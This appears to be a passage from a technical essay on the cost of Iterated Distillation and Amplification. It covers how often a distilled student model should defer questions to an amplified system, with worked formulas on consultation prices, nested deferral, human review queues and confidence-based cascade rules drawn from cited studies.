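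Another fair comparison is with the best single model available at the same cost. If a student with consultations costs 6 units per question, a developer could instead run a larger model that costs 6 units per call and never defers. Because the costs are equal, the overhead is zero and only the quality of the answers is left to compare. Bouchard made this comparison with eight language models on five benchmarks. Cascades of two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score.

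Zellinger and Thomson's results were less favourable to the cascade. In their tests, the large model alone usually beat it once a mistake cost as little as 10 cents. This is compatible with Bouchard's finding, because Bouchard held the budget fixed, whereas Zellinger and Thomson let the buyer pay for the large model on every question whenever avoiding mistakes was worth it. A buyer of an IDA system could likewise send every question to the amplified system, but at A = 1,000 that would cost 1,000 times as much as using the student alone, so mistakes would have to be very expensive to justify it. Neither study tested a system that expensive.

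### Spreading the cost of training

The amplified system also costs money before release, when it produces the student's training answers. Call the number of these answers L, and let N be the number of questions the student handles before a new version replaces it. If each training answer costs as much as a consultation, training adds LA/N units to each question:

C = 1 + g + dA + LA/N

This counts only the cost of producing the training answers, not the cost of adjusting the student's parameters, since a rival has to be trained too.

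Suppose the amplified system produces 100,000 training answers at a cost of A = 1,000 units each, and the student then handles a billion questions. The training answers cost 100 million units in total, or 0.1 units per question. If the student defers 0.1 per cent of its questions, the amplified system has to answer another million at the same cost each. This adds 1 unit per question, ten times the cost of the training answers.

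A larger volume of questions lowers the training cost per question but not the deferral cost. Deferral adds 1 unit per question at any volume, while training adds 0.01 units with ten billion questions and 10 units with ten million. The two are equal when N = L/d, which is 100 million questions in this example. Training may therefore be the larger cost for a specialised product with few users, or for a developer who replaces the student every few weeks.

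Christiano's optimism about cost relies on this spreading. In the scheme he describes in his Arbital essay, people might spend several hours and make hundreds of queries to AI assistants to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a minute. As with the searching in Saunders's argument, all of this happens in training and adds nothing to the running cost. A system a tenth as efficient as its unaligned counterpart could then oversee the training of an efficient one. In the formula, its price ratio of 10 would appear only in the training term.

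He also proposes ways to keep L small. One is to reward the AI in every training trial with an easily measured proxy, such as how much money it earned, and to ask the overseer for a judgement in only a small random share of trials. In those trials, the AI also receives a correction, which is the difference between the overseer's judgement and the proxy, divided by that share. If the overseer judges 1 per cent of trials, for example, the correction is 100 times the difference. On average, the AI gets the reward the overseer would have given. The share can be very small if the proxy is usually close to the overseer's judgement. If it is not, the large corrections make the training signal erratic.

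In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, training with amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on ready-made correct answers, because the amplified system had to produce the answers first. But it needed only tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The questions were small algorithmic puzzles, and a short program stood in for the human expert. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations.

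*Human in the counterfactual loop*, another essay by Christiano, describes a system that keeps consulting people after release but can still share the cost with other systems. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it asks a person with a small probability, "say 0.001%", and otherwise acts on its own prediction of what the person would say. If asking the person costs 10,000 units, this adds an average of 0.1 units each time the system needs feedback. The person's answers are used to improve the predictions, so many similar systems can learn from them. If 100 systems split the cost equally, each bears 0.001 units.

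Deferral differs because the student hands over a question to get that question answered. A hundred systems that each defer 0.1 per cent of their questions need a hundred times as many consultations as one such system, unless the same questions recur. The developer can recover part of the cost by also training the student on the answers, as Nie and colleagues did with their small models. Each consultation still costs A units when it happens, and the saving comes later, if the training leads the student to defer fewer questions.

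## Pricing one consultation of the amplified system

The limits on the deferral rate all depend on the price ratio, A, and the values used so far have been hypothetical. To estimate A for a real system, a developer adds up the price of everything one consultation uses and divides the total by the price of a student call. A consultation uses model calls, the text processed and generated in those calls, and often a person's time. It also makes the user wait, which can matter more than these other demands.

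### From calls and minutes to a price ratio

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually charge more for tokens a model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $5. A student call that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 then costs $0.001 for input and $0.001 for output, or $0.002 in total.

Suppose the amplified system makes one such call to split a question and five to answer the parts. A final call reads the question and the five answers, 2,000 tokens in all, and writes the combined answer for $0.003. The consultation costs $0.015, so A is 7.5. If a person who earns $80 an hour also spends 15 minutes on the consultation, its cost rises to just over $20 and A rises to about 10,000.

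Without the person, A is close to seven, the number of calls, because the calls are of similar length. In many systems, call lengths differ more. A coding agent, for example, works on a programming task over many rounds, reading files and running commands. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that each of the agent's calls receives the whole conversation so far, so the token count grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text each one repeats. If 20 calls start from 1,000 tokens and each adds 500 to the conversation, together they read 115,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for 20 isolated calls of 1,000 tokens. IDA isolates its sub-questions for safety, but isolation also saves money. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently read (prompt caching), which lowers the bill but not the number of tokens the model processes.

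### What amplification cost in 2018

Christiano and colleagues measured how much computation amplification takes on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after, say, 40 shuffles. The model can get the answer from two easier questions, first asking where the item is after 20 shuffles and then where an item starting from that position is after 20 more. The other four puzzles are evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function over matching inputs, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the label of the group a point belongs to.

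The program that stood in for the human expert gave 6,000 demonstrations for the variable assignments, 24,000 for the shortest paths, and somewhere in between for each of the other puzzles. If people had done this work at one minute per item and $80 an hour, 24,000 demonstrations would have cost $32,000. At the same rate, just ten million of the correct answers that ordinary training needed would have cost about $13 million.

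According to a footnote in the paper, producing one amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the student and as many to the model that imitated the expert. If both kinds of call take the same amount of computation, A in these experiments was between 6 and 20. Amplification only doubled the computation per question in training because the researchers trained on each answer about ten times, so producing an answer took roughly as much computation as learning from it. A consultation after release usually serves one user once, so that factor of 2 doesn't apply.

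A realistic system could fall well outside that range. The puzzles were short strings of symbols, the program that split them cost almost nothing to run, and the student answered every sub-question itself. Christiano and colleagues also point out that their experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

### What multi-call systems cost now

The nearest recent evidence comes from systems where several agents share a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team, using six benchmarks that included financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Agents that worked separately and combined their outputs at the end averaged 11.4, agents that debated one another averaged 26.1, and agents assigned work by an orchestrator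 averaged 27.7. A hybrid of the last two averaged 44.3.

The orchestrated team most resembles an amplified system. It took 3.8 times as many turns as the single agent, but a student answers in one call. If a turn costs as much as a student call, the better estimate of A from this experiment is therefore about 28. A turn may well cost less, because every design had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, so designs with more turns had fewer tokens per turn.

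The number of turns also rose faster than the number of agents. On Kim and colleagues' fitted trend, doubling the team multiplies the turns by about 3.3, and ten agents would need 157 turns. IDA's calls should grow roughly in proportion to the number of parts, because its workers do not talk to one another. The total still matters more than the average per worker. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

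*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger ratio, from running eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. The 3,500 figure compares different tasks, so it is closer to what a service would face if its student answered short questions and its consultations were long pieces of work. It does not measure the extra tokens needed to answer the same question more carefully.

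Bai and colleagues also show that A is hard to predict. When the same agent tackled the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. Models also used more tokens on the problems that none of them solved than on those that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Estimating A from a random sample of questions, instead of the hard ones a student defers, would therefore probably give too low a figure. The models' own predictions would not help much, because they correlated only weakly or moderately with actual token use and were consistently too low. The safest way to estimate A is from a log of consultations on questions the student actually deferred.

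Counting only the calls that answer sub-questions would also underestimate the price. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured one system's token use on three puzzles. Work on the parts used about half of the tokens (46 to 56 per cent), and the rest went on designing the team and deciding which agent should act next. Some of this kind of overhead is waste. According to *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026), code-review systems with five agents use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and 29 to 38 per cent of these are background text sent to agents that don't use it.

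Teams are not always more expensive than a single agent. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, although the two groups worked on different scenarios. But the single agent in such comparisons also makes many calls. Compared with a student that answers in one short call, the measurements are consistent with an A of anywhere from about ten to several thousand, excluding the cost of human time.

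### When the student defers the parts as well

All of this assumes that the student answers the sub-questions itself. If it can also defer those, each deferral starts another consultation inside the first.

Let n be the number of sub-calls in a consultation and h the cost of everything else in it, including splitting the question, combining the answers and paying any people involved. Each sub-call costs 1 unit for the student's attempt plus, with probability d, another A units for a further consultation. With a free gate, the price of a consultation is

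A = h + n(1 + dA)

Moving the terms that contain A to one side gives A(1 − nd) = h + n, and therefore

A = (h + n)/(1 − nd)

With n = 20 and h = 0, a consultation whose sub-calls never defer costs 20 units. If the sub-calls defer 4 per cent of the time, nd is 0.8 and A rises to 20/0.2 = 100. Each consultation starts an average of 0.8 more, those start another 0.64, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … is 5, so one deferred question leads to an average of five consultations of 20 calls each.

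The formula gives a finite expected cost only when nd is below 1. At a deferral rate of 5 per cent, each of these consultations starts one more on average, so the expected cost is infinite. The table shows how quickly the cost rises as the deferral rate approaches 5 per cent.

| Deferral rate | A with nested deferral | Average cost per question if sub-calls never defer | Average cost per question with nested deferral |
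|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 1.2 units | 1.25 units |
| 2% | 33 | 1.4 units | 1.67 units |
| 4% | 100 | 1.8 units | 5 units |
| 4.5% | 200 | 1.9 units | 10 units |
| 4.9% | 1,000 | 1.98 units | 50 units |

Nesting hardly matters to a developer with a tight budget. To keep the overhead within 10 per cent when n is 20, the student can defer up to 0.5 per cent of questions without nesting and 0.45 per cent with it. For an overhead of 100 per cent, nesting halves the limit from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If h is also 20, in line with the finding that about half the tokens go on coordination, coordination doubles the price at a 4 per cent deferral rate from 100 units to 200.

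The derivation assumes that sub-calls are independent and have the same deferral rate at every level. If sub-questions tend to fail together, the average number of calls stays the same as long as the rate does, but the number varies more from one consultation to the next. The variation is large even when sub-calls are independent. In the example with a 4 per cent rate, 44 per cent of consultations use only the basic 20 calls, but the standard deviation is 196 calls, almost twice the average. This variation averages out over the many consultations of a large service, but an individual user may face a very long wait.

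The assumption of equal rates is more doubtful. Decomposition is supposed to produce easier questions, which the student should defer less often. Suppose it defers 4 per cent of users' questions, 2 per cent of their parts, and so on, halving at each level. A is then about 30 instead of 100. But the parts come from questions the student could not handle, so they may be harder than the average question from a user. The deferral rate on sub-questions determines whether the price stays finite, so a developer should measure it separately.

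A developer can also limit the nesting. If a consultation's sub-calls may defer but the calls beneath those may not, A in the example is 20 × (1 + 0.04 × 20) = 36. The fast-and-slow proposal includes such a limit, since its slow process makes at most a fixed number of calls. But the student then has to answer some sub-questions it would otherwise defer, and its mistakes can spread to the final answer.

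### The price of a person's time

A service that answered a million questions a day at $0.002 each would spend $2,000 a day. If the student deferred 0.1 per cent of them to a consultation led by a person and costing $20, the thousand consultations would add $20,000, making the daily bill eleven times as large. At 15 minutes each, they would also take 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. To keep the added cost to 10 per cent, the service could afford only ten consultations a day.

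When deferrals are nested, A depends heavily on which consultations a person leads. In the earlier example with 20 sub-calls and a 4 per cent deferral rate, one deferred question led to an average of five consultations. If a person leads all five, A is about 50,000. If a person leads only the first and models lead the others, A is about 10,100. The model that Christiano and colleagues trained to imitate the expert's decisions would be a suitable replacement for the person, although they used it to produce training data.

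The person's share also grows over time because models are getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark results with model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year on benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and software engineering. The estimate for software engineering is so uncertain that the data are consistent with no fall at all.

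If the price of a student call falls fivefold in a year and the person still costs $20, A rises from 10,000 to 50,000. The daily bill in the example drops from $22,000 to $20,400, while the bill of a rival that uses the same model without consultations drops from $2,000 to $400, so the scheme becomes much less competitive. To keep its overhead constant, it would need to cut its deferral rate from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent within the year, or the person's time per consultation from 15 minutes to 3. It would need another fivefold cut the following year if the price of a student call kept falling at the same rate.

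This applies only to the human part. If a consultation consists entirely of calls to the same model as the student, a fall in price affects both equally, so A does not change. How fast prices fall also depends on how capable the student needs to be. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on a set of difficult science questions and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the top group but only 1.7-fold in the bottom one. At the slower rate, A would rise from 10,000 to 17,000 in a year.

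A may even fall for a developer who always upgrades to the best available model. The cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If a student call became three times as expensive, a $20 consultation would cost as much as about 3,300 student calls instead of 10,000. But A would fall because every answer had become more expensive, and this would help the scheme compete only if its rivals upgraded too.

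### The cost of waiting

A tree of model calls need not be slow, because independent calls can run at the same time. The delay depends on the number of steps that must run in sequence. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built from an 8-billion-parameter model took 7.9 seconds per question, while the same model as a single agent took 21.8 seconds. The team was faster because its calls were short, while the single agent had to reread its whole history at every turn.

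People cause longer delays, mainly because questions have to queue for them. Suppose 1,000 questions arrive each hour and one reviewer, who handles an average of 12 cases an hour, takes the questions the student defers. The simplest model of such a queue is known as M/M/1. It has one server, arrivals occur at random at a steady average rate, and the time each case takes varies according to an exponential distribution, so most cases are short and a few are long. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the average time from arrival to answer is

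W = 1/(μ − λ) hours

At a deferral rate of 0.9 per cent, nine cases arrive per hour and the average time per case is 1/(12 − 9) hours, or 20 minutes. At 1.1 per cent, eleven cases arrive per hour and the average time rises to 1/(12 − 11) hours, or 60 minutes. The reviewer spends five minutes on each case at either rate, and the rest of the time is waiting. At 1.2 per cent, the queue keeps growing. A change in the deferral rate too small to notice in the bill can therefore triple the delay, and so can a surge in demand.

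If delay is priced at $1 a minute, as Zellinger and Thomson suggest for medical note-taking, waiting adds $20 to the average consultation at the lower deferral rate and $60 at the higher one. By comparison, the reviewer's five minutes cost less than $7 at $80 an hour.

Hiring a second reviewer cuts the average time at the higher rate from 60 minutes to just over 6, but each reviewer is then idle more than half the time. If both are paid for the whole hour, each consultation costs about $14.50, compared with about $7.30 with one reviewer. A should therefore include the cost of the spare capacity needed to keep waits short.

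The average response time barely reflects the delay for deferred questions. At a deferral rate of 1.1 per cent, an hour's wait for each of them adds only about 40 seconds to the average. Many services instead set targets for their slowest answers, such as the time within which 99 per cent of users get a reply. If every consultation takes longer than every student answer, that time depends only on the student until the deferral rate passes 1 per cent, when the slowest hundredth of answers are all consultations. In the example with one reviewer, raising the rate from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent increases the 99 per cent figure from the student's response time, perhaps a second, to nearly six minutes.

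### Making consultations cheaper

The simplest way to save money is to avoid rereading the same material. Christiano and colleagues split their student into a part that reads the background material and a part that answers questions about it, so that it could read the material once and reuse the result. This made training about ten times faster. If reading accounts for 90 per cent of the cost of a student call, ten sub-questions about the same document cost as much as 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 calls instead of 10. Prompt caching offers a similar saving in commercial systems, where Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the usual rate.

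Supervision can also remove unnecessary work. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) describes an agent that monitors a multi-agent system and intervenes to reduce pointless exchanges. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, it reduced token use by an average of about 36 per cent. The supervisor itself used about 15 per cent as many tokens as the original system, and it slowed the system slightly. Savings of this size are small compared with the range of possible values for A.

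In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) paid for only the beginning of the expensive model's answer, which the cheap model used as a hint when writing its own complete answer. In their main experiments, the cheap model had 3 billion parameters and the expensive one 70 billion, and a full answer from the expensive model cost roughly 90 to 130 times as much.

The most successful version is a cascade. The cheap model attempts each question two or three times, and the system accepts the answer if enough attempts agree. Otherwise, a small trained predictor estimates how long a hint the cheap model needs. The system buys a hint of that length, or the full answer if the hint would have to be very long.

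Dong and colleagues tested this on two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of programming problems. They tuned every method to reach at least 90 per cent of the expensive model's accuracy at the lowest cost. Hints were cheapest on all four sets, costing 20 to 45 per cent less than a cascade that also checks for agreement but buys whole answers. With default settings, the hint system cost 33 to 65 per cent less than sending every problem to the expensive model. But on the school-level word problems it answered 89.1 per cent correctly, compared with 94.3 per cent for the whole-answer cascade and 98 per cent for the expensive model, so part of the saving came from accepting more mistakes. It also cost about 45 times as much as the cheap model alone.

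A hint saves money if the rest of the expensive model's answer would have cost more than the cheap model's extra attempt. With such a large price gap, this is nearly always true. The saving is limited because the expensive model still has to read the whole question. On programming problems, hints shorter than about 40 per cent of the full answer also did not reliably improve results.

A better student needs less of the expensive model's answer. To get 89 per cent of the word problems right, the model with 3 billion parameters needed 70 per cent of that answer, while the one with 8 billion needed 30 per cent. If this carries over to IDA, consultations could become cheaper relative to student calls with each round of training, one of the two ways to meet Christiano's standard of a shrinking share of costs.

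It would not carry over directly. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, but an amplified system has to run its whole tree before it can write the first word, so cutting its answer short would save almost nothing. A useful hint would have to come from an early stage, such as the list of sub-questions or the answer to the most important one.

A reviewer could save time by giving hints. If the reviewer spends one minute pointing out what the student overlooked, the review costs $1.33 instead of $20, and A falls from 10,000 to about 670. If a third of these hints fail and the reviewer then spends the full 15 minutes, A still averages only about 4,000. This saving depends on noticing when a hint has failed. Dong and colleagues worked with problems whose answers a program can check, but the questions IDA is meant for have no such check.

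## Choosing how many questions to hand back

Cheaper consultations help only if the student uses them for the right questions. The standard rule for choosing them comes from research on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that may decline to answer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) credits it to C. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, which must be less than 1 for declining to be worthwhile. The classifier should then decline whenever its chance of being wrong is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if it is more than 80 per cent sure, and how far above 80 makes no difference. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives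 a version for mistakes of different sizes, in which the classifier declines when its expected loss is at least c.

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining, as if whoever takes over the question always gets it right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for a second model that can also be wrong, which is to defer if the expected reduction in errors exceeds the cost of calling that model. For a student and an amplified system, the rule in dollars is to defer if

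V × (pₛ − pₐ) > K

Here V is the cost of a mistake, K is the cost of a consultation, and pₛ and pₐ are the probabilities that the student and the amplified system get the question wrong. If the amplified system never errs (pₐ = 0), the student should defer when pₛ is above K/V. If a consultation costs $1 and a mistake costs $100, the student should defer every question it has more than a 1 per cent chance of getting wrong.

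### How the stakes set the rate

The best deferral rate for the same student can therefore vary widely between jobs. Suppose a student call costs 2 cents and a consultation costs $1, so A is 50. The student gets 8 per cent of questions wrong, and its confidence is calibrated. Its risk of error is 1 per cent on 60 per cent of questions, 10 per cent on another 30 per cent, and 44 per cent on the remaining 10 per cent. Assume also that the amplified system never errs and the gate is free.

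| Price of a mistake | Risk above which the student defers | Deferral rate | Wrong answers left | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100% | 0% | 8% | 1 unit |
| $5 | 20% | 10% | 3.6% | 6 units |
| $20 | 5% | 40% | 0.6% | 21 units |
| $200 | 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 51 units |

In the last row, the student's calls are wasted, and the developer would do better to send everything straight to the amplified system for 50 units.

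Zellinger and Thomson estimate V for medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts. The average payout is about $500,000, and they calculate that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so V is about $333 per error. At that value, the student in the example should defer every question to a $1 consultation but only 40 per cent of questions to a $20 consultation with a person. The estimate leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so the true value is probably higher.

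Stakes also differ between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of declining that depends on the input, and the rule works the same way when the cost of a mistake depends on the question. A $1 consultation is worthwhile for a question with a 1 per cent risk of error and $1,000 at stake, where the expected loss is $10, but not for one with a 44 per cent risk and $1 at stake, where the expected loss is 44 cents. A student that defers on confidence alone would make the wrong choice on both, keeping the first question and handing back the second.

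Developers who cap the deferral rate to control costs also implicitly put a price on mistakes. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising errors with a cap on deferrals is equivalent to minimising errors plus a fixed charge for each deferral. In the example, a cap of 10 per cent lets the student defer only its most doubtful group, which is the right choice if a mistake costs between $2.27 and $10. If a mistake costs more than $10, the cap loses more money on mistakes than it saves on consultations.

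### The least deferral that reaches a target

A developer may not know what a mistake costs but still have a target, such as at most 2 per cent wrong answers. Let eₛ be the student's error rate, eₐ the amplified system's and e* the target. If the system picks the questions to defer at random, its error rate is (1 − d)eₛ + deₐ, and it meets the target when

d ≥ (eₛ − e*)/(eₛ − eₐ)

If the student errs on 8 per cent of questions and the amplified system never errs, random deferral has to hand back 6/8, or 75 per cent, of all questions to reach a target error rate of 2 per cent.

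A perfect selector defers only questions that the student would get wrong and the amplified system would get right. Each consultation then removes one mistake, so the least possible deferral rate is

d = eₛ − e*

In the example, the perfect selector defers 6 per cent of questions and random deferral defers 75 per cent. If A = 50 and the gate adds no units, the average question takes 1 + 0.75 × 50 = 38.5 units with random deferral and 1 + 0.06 × 50 = 4 units with the perfect selector.

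The perfect selector still makes the system four times as expensive as the student alone. No selector can bring the cost below 1 + A(eₛ − e*), so the student's own error rate limits how competitive the scheme can be. To keep the overhead within t, the student needs

eₛ ≤ e* + t/A

At A = 50, the student's error rate can be as high as 4 per cent if the overhead is 100 per cent, but only 2.2 per cent if the overhead is 10 per cent. At A = 1,000, these limits fall to 2.1 and 2.01 per cent, so the student must be almost as accurate as the finished system before a deferral rule is added. If more training cuts the student's error rate from 8 to 5 per cent, the perfect selector's deferral rate halves, from 6 to 3 per cent.

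However, the student alone makes four times as many mistakes. The perfect selector uses 3 more units per question on average, which cost 6 cents and prevent 0.06 mistakes, or $1 per mistake prevented. Many buyers would pay that. But a rival that reaches a 2 per cent error rate by itself for less than 4 units per question would undercut the scheme, however well the student chose what to defer.

### Between a random and a perfect selector

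Real selectors defer some questions that the student would have answered correctly. Let b be the net share of consultations that turn a wrong answer into a right one, after subtracting any that do the reverse. The deferral rate needed to reach the target is

d = (eₛ − e*)/b

In the example, the calibrated student with three groups of questions has a b between 8 per cent, the value for random deferral, and 100 per cent, the value for a perfect selector. Deferring its most doubtful 10 per cent of questions removes 4.4 percentage points of error. To remove the other 1.6 points, it must defer another 16 per cent of all questions, drawn from the middle group, where it gets only one in ten wrong.

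| Selector | Deferral rate needed | Consultations that fix a mistake | Cost per question at A = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 8% | 38.5 units |
| Calibrated student | 26% | 23% | 14 units |
| Perfect | 6% | 100% | 4 units |

This student's confidence is exactly right on average, yet it needs more than four times as many consultations as the perfect selector. This is because one in ten of its answers in the middle group is wrong, and its confidence doesn't show which ones.

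Zellinger and Thomson express the effect of a selector as a correction to random deferral. Let D be 1 for a deferred question and 0 for any other. The system's error rate is

(1 − d)eₛ + deₐ − Cov(D, student wrong) + Cov(D, amplified system wrong)

The covariance, Cov, of two events is positive when they happen together more often than they would by chance. If the calibrated student deferred at random with d = 26 per cent, 5.92 per cent of answers would be wrong. The covariance between the student deferring and being wrong is 3.92 percentage points, which lowers the error rate to 2 per cent.

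In Zellinger and Thomson's experiments, this correction mattered more than the small model's accuracy. The large model alone usually won once a mistake cost more than 10 cents, but the cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B remained the better choice in most of the cases they tested, even when a mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate by itself than Llama 3.3 70B, another of the small models they tried, but better at judging whether its own answers were correct. It also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have inflated its results, although they think the effect was small because the grader could see the correct answers. A developer whose selector is far from perfect may therefore gain more from a student that is good at judging its own answers than from a slightly more accurate one.

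The distilled model's confidence is enough to decide which questions to hand back only if the amplified system is about equally reliable on everything. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that deferring based on the first model's confidence gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and deferral rate if the second model's chance of error is the same for every question. This method can fail when the second model is a specialist. They tested it with a small image classifier that deferred to a larger one trained on dogs and only a few other images. The small classifier often deferred on pictures of other things, where the larger one was no help. A rule that also considered the larger model's confidence deferred mainly on dogs and was more accurate at the same deferral rate.

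In a second experiment, the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories had random labels. Neither model could learn those categories, so the small model had low confidence on them, and confidence-based deferral sent them to the second model without any benefit. A small neural network trained to predict when the second model would do better learned not to defer these images. In another test, however, a network of this kind with two hidden layers of just 64 and 16 units overfit its training examples and did much worse on new ones.

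An amplified system may well be a specialist in this sense. It is strong on questions that split into parts and weak on the kind Wei Dai had in mind, where the answer comes as a flash of insight. A student that defers whenever it is unsure would often consult the system on those insight questions. The end-to-end training that Evans and colleagues proposed would avoid this.

### Why confidence in a written answer misleads

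A classifier gives one probability for the label it picks, but a language model gives one for each token of its answer, so the deferral rule has to combine them into a single score. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the obvious ways of combining them introduce errors of their own. The experiments used FLAN-T5, a 2022 family of models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and mainly studied deferral from the Base model to the Large model.

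One possible score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities, but it penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer scores 0.59 and a 50-token answer scores 0.005, so the student defers long answers whether or not they are good. Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty but overcorrects. In a French-to-English translation test, using the averaged score meant deferring too many short answers.

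Both scores can also be high when the most important token is doubtful. Suppose a 50-token answer has 49 routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, and a person's name with a probability of 0.2. The geometric mean is 0.96. An answer with 50 tokens at 0.95 scores slightly lower, so the student would defer it before the answer with the name, even though that name is probably wrong.

Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at particular points in the range of token probabilities. The lowest probability in an answer worked well for detecting translations that contained unknown symbols or kept repeating a phrase. A score based on the more confident tokens picked out short, uncertain answers instead. Neither was best on every task, so they trained a small model to combine several such scores and predict when the larger language model would be right and the smaller one wrong.

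They compared each score with random deferral by averaging accuracy over all deferral rates. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the whole-answer probability did 13 per cent worse than random deferral, the average token probability did 4 per cent better, and the trained rule did 15 per cent better. On questions in Swahili, the whole-answer probability did 10 per cent better than random and the average did 5 per cent worse. Current models are far larger and write much longer answers, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. But length and routine wording still affect any score that adds up or averages token probabilities, and a developer who doesn't test a score on the task could pay for consultations that work no better than random ones.

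### What a good score has to separate

Bouchard's study of cascades gives the most detailed recent account of what a score must do. His theory begins with the threshold. In a two-model cascade with a fixed budget, the best threshold satisfies

(accuracy of the expensive model − accuracy of the cheap model) = λ × (cost of the expensive model)

for questions whose score is exactly at the threshold. The number λ is the accuracy gained per unit of money from the last question deferred. Its inverse is the cost of preventing one more mistake, so this is the Chow-style rule again, with the budget determining V.

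Preventing the last mistake can cost far more than the average. With the calibrated student, each mistake prevented costs $1/0.44 = $2.27 in the most doubtful group and $10 in the middle group. At a deferral rate of 26 per cent, the average is $4.33. If a mistake cost $5, a developer who looked only at the average would think the money well spent, even though every consultation in the middle group would lose money.

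The condition also covers consultations whose cost varies with the score. If the most doubtful questions need trees five times as large, preventing a mistake in that group costs $11.36, and the student should defer the middle group first. An amplified system's trees grow with the difficulty of the question, so the questions with the lowest confidence are not necessarily the best ones to hand over.

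In a longer cascade, where several models take over in turn, the gain per unit of downstream cost has to be equal at every threshold. Suppose one more dollar of deferrals fixes ten answers at one threshold and three at another. Moving a dollar from the second to the first fixes seven more answers overall, and the developer should keep moving money until the two rates match. Bouchard's search procedure based on this condition came within 0.07 percentage points of the best accuracy found by trying every threshold.

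His other theoretical result concerns the quality of the confidence score. The usual measure is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a score that separates right from wrong perfectly. The calibrated student in the example has an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half.

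For two models, Bouchard proves that the accuracy gained over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

aₛ(1 − aₛ)(AUROCₛ − ½) − aₐ(1 − aₐ)(AUROCₐ − ½)

In IDA's terms, aₛ and aₐ are the accuracies of the student and the amplified system. AUROCₛ measures how well the student's score separates the student's right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROCₐ measures how well the same score separates the amplified system's right answers from its wrong ones. A high AUROCₐ reduces the gain because it means the student defers the questions that the amplified system also gets wrong. The formula is Zellinger and Thomson's correction averaged over every deferral rate.

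For a student that is 92 per cent accurate with an AUROCₛ of 0.9, the average gain is 2.9 percentage points if its score carries no information about the amplified system's mistakes. If AUROCₐ is also 0.9, the gain falls to 2.2 points when the amplified system is 98 per cent accurate and to 0.7 points when it is 94 per cent accurate. Shared difficulty therefore reduces the gain most when the amplified system is only slightly more accurate than the student.

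Bouchard's eight models ranged from the small Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and his five benchmarks covered general knowledge, short factual questions, mathematics and programming. The most expensive model cost 53 to 115 times as much per question as the cheapest. Of the nine scores he compared, five came directly from token probabilities, two were trained to predict whether the current model was right, and two were trained to predict how much better the next model would do. For each of 500 budgets, he chose the models and thresholds using half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half, repeating this over 50 different splits.

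Two-model cascades would have kept some of their 2.1 to 8.2 point gain over the best single model even if they had deferred questions at random. If one model costs 1 unit per question and another costs 50, a buyer with 25 units per question has to use the cheap model for everything or mix the two, and mixing at random gains part of the difference in accuracy between them.

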